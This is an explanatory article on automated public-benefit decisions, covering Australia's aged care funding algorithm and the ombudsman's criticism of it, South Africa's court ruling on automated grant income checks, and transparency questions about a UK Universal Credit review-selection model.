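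Legally, an official called an assessment delegate makes the decision. But according to an internal note in the Australian Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *FOI 26-2690* (2026), delegates must follow the methods set out in the rules, which for home support means the algorithm. The government had removed the power to override it before the launch in November 2025, so an assessor couldn't change a result they thought was plainly wrong.

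Hindustan Times' *Australia's aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone's listening* explains how the designers chose what the algorithm should reproduce. Experts looked at possible answers and estimated how much support each person would need, so the algorithm was designed to reproduce expert opinion. Ideally, the designers would have assessed many people, recorded the care each received, and checked which amounts of care led to good results, but there is no public evidence that anyone did this. Nobody outside the government can tell how well the experts' opinion matches what people need. A mistake of one level is worth between A$5,300 and A$20,000 a year.

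The government reasonably wanted consistent results for thousands of people, since two assessors can disagree about the same person. But if experts' judgement was good enough to build the formula, it is hard to see why an assessor who had met the person should have no say when the formula failed.

According to UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care assessment algorithm unfair*, which summarises the Guardian's coverage, Anderson found that the government had given a misleading impression of its preparations. It had held trials and consultations on earlier versions of the tool and previous legislation, but its public information suggested that they covered the current tool and rules. There had been no meaningful consultation on the current model. Aged Care Guide reports that a Senate hearing was similarly told that nobody had trialled the algorithm before the rollout.

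Anderson also found no meaningful public explanation of how the algorithm turns answers into a funding level. Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions* reports his view that the department did not understand, and might still not understand, key parts of the legal framework it had created. He made ten recommendations, including changing the law to let assessors correct mistakes. Since July, they have been able to refer errors to the department, but he doubted this was enough. Ministers said they would consider his report and that an independent review would be released in the first half of 2027.

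Appeals give some idea of the problem. Aged Care Guide reports that reviewers changed or set aside 132 decisions, 59% of those they ruled on, and upheld 92. Applicants withdrew another 215 requests, and 102 had no legal standing. The 59% can't be read as the tool's error rate, because people who are content with their funding rarely appeal, and the figure excludes anyone who got too little and didn't realise it.

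### When a bank deposit counted as income

In January 2025, South Africa's High Court ruled on what the government's data meant in an automated system for assessing grant applicants, which had already been running for years. The case concerned the Social Relief of Distress grant, which began in May 2020 and pays R370 (about $23) a month to people with no income and no other grant. Mark Gaffley, a legal scholar at the University of the Witwatersrand, explains that regulations passed in April 2022 made applications online-only. The government used automated checks to compare applicants' incomes against bank accounts and government databases, and in many cases the regulations treated the automated result as final.

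One test for income was whether any money had reached the applicant's bank account, so a loan from a cousin or money held for a neighbour would count. The databases were also out of date, so they probably listed some unemployed people as employed. Rejected applicants could appeal only online.

The number of people receiving the grant fell from 16 million at the start to 5.6 million in 2022. The government estimated the target group that year at about 18.3 million. Gaffley attributes the drop to the new application process. The totals alone can't show how many of the people who stopped receiving the grant were entitled to it, since a stricter check would also remove people who weren't. But the gap between recipients and the target group is too large to assume that the checks were working.

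The Institute for Economic Justice, a think tank, and the campaign group #PayTheGrants sued the government. The High Court declared several of the regulations unconstitutional and invalid, including those authorising the automated bank and database checks. The government appealed, and Gaffley says the case is awaiting a hearing in the Supreme Court of Appeal. He warns that a government victory could set a precedent for putting digital efficiency ahead of constitutional safeguards.

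The ruling shows that a court can examine what a data field means as well as whether it is accurate, because a bank can accurately record a deposit that isn't income. It doesn't make automated checks unlawful in themselves. The judgment also came almost three years after the regulations, which is a long time for someone with no income to wait.

### What claimants can learn about a British trial

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions is testing a machine-learning model that helps choose which Universal Credit claims staff review. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* reports that the model's role is limited to this selection and that staff will always decide whether to change a payment. The department says such reviews have saved £1.7 billion by preventing incorrect payments. Its most senior official, Sarah Healey, said the trial would follow existing safeguards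 and equality standards, and that the department would consider alternatives if the model performed poorly.

The public can learn that the model exists, what officials will use it for, and who makes the final decision. The department says some of its selection criteria must stay confidential to protect the integrity of the benefit system. This is a fair reason not to publish a list of warning signs, since a dishonest claimant could use the list to avoid them.

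The risk of helping people cheat is a weaker reason for keeping the model's target secret. In its reported statements, the department doesn't specify whether the model predicts fraud, any overpayment, or any mistake. A model trained only on overpayments would not learn to find claimants who were getting too little. If it was trained on errors that staff found in earlier reviews, it would also have few examples of the kinds of claim they seldom checked. Publishing the label the model was trained on would let people ask about both problems and would hardly help anyone cheat.

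The Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group, says that the department's earlier tools disproportionately flagged older people, disabled people and claimants from outside the UK. It calculates that only 21% of reviews find a payment error. The threshold rule justifies reviewing a claim with a 21% chance of error only if missing an error is nearly four times as bad as reviewing a correct claim. That may be right if most errors are large and a review takes ten minutes, but it is harder to defend if a review means weeks of worry for someone who has done nothing wrong. The department could publish the weight it gives to an unnecessary review without revealing any warning signs.
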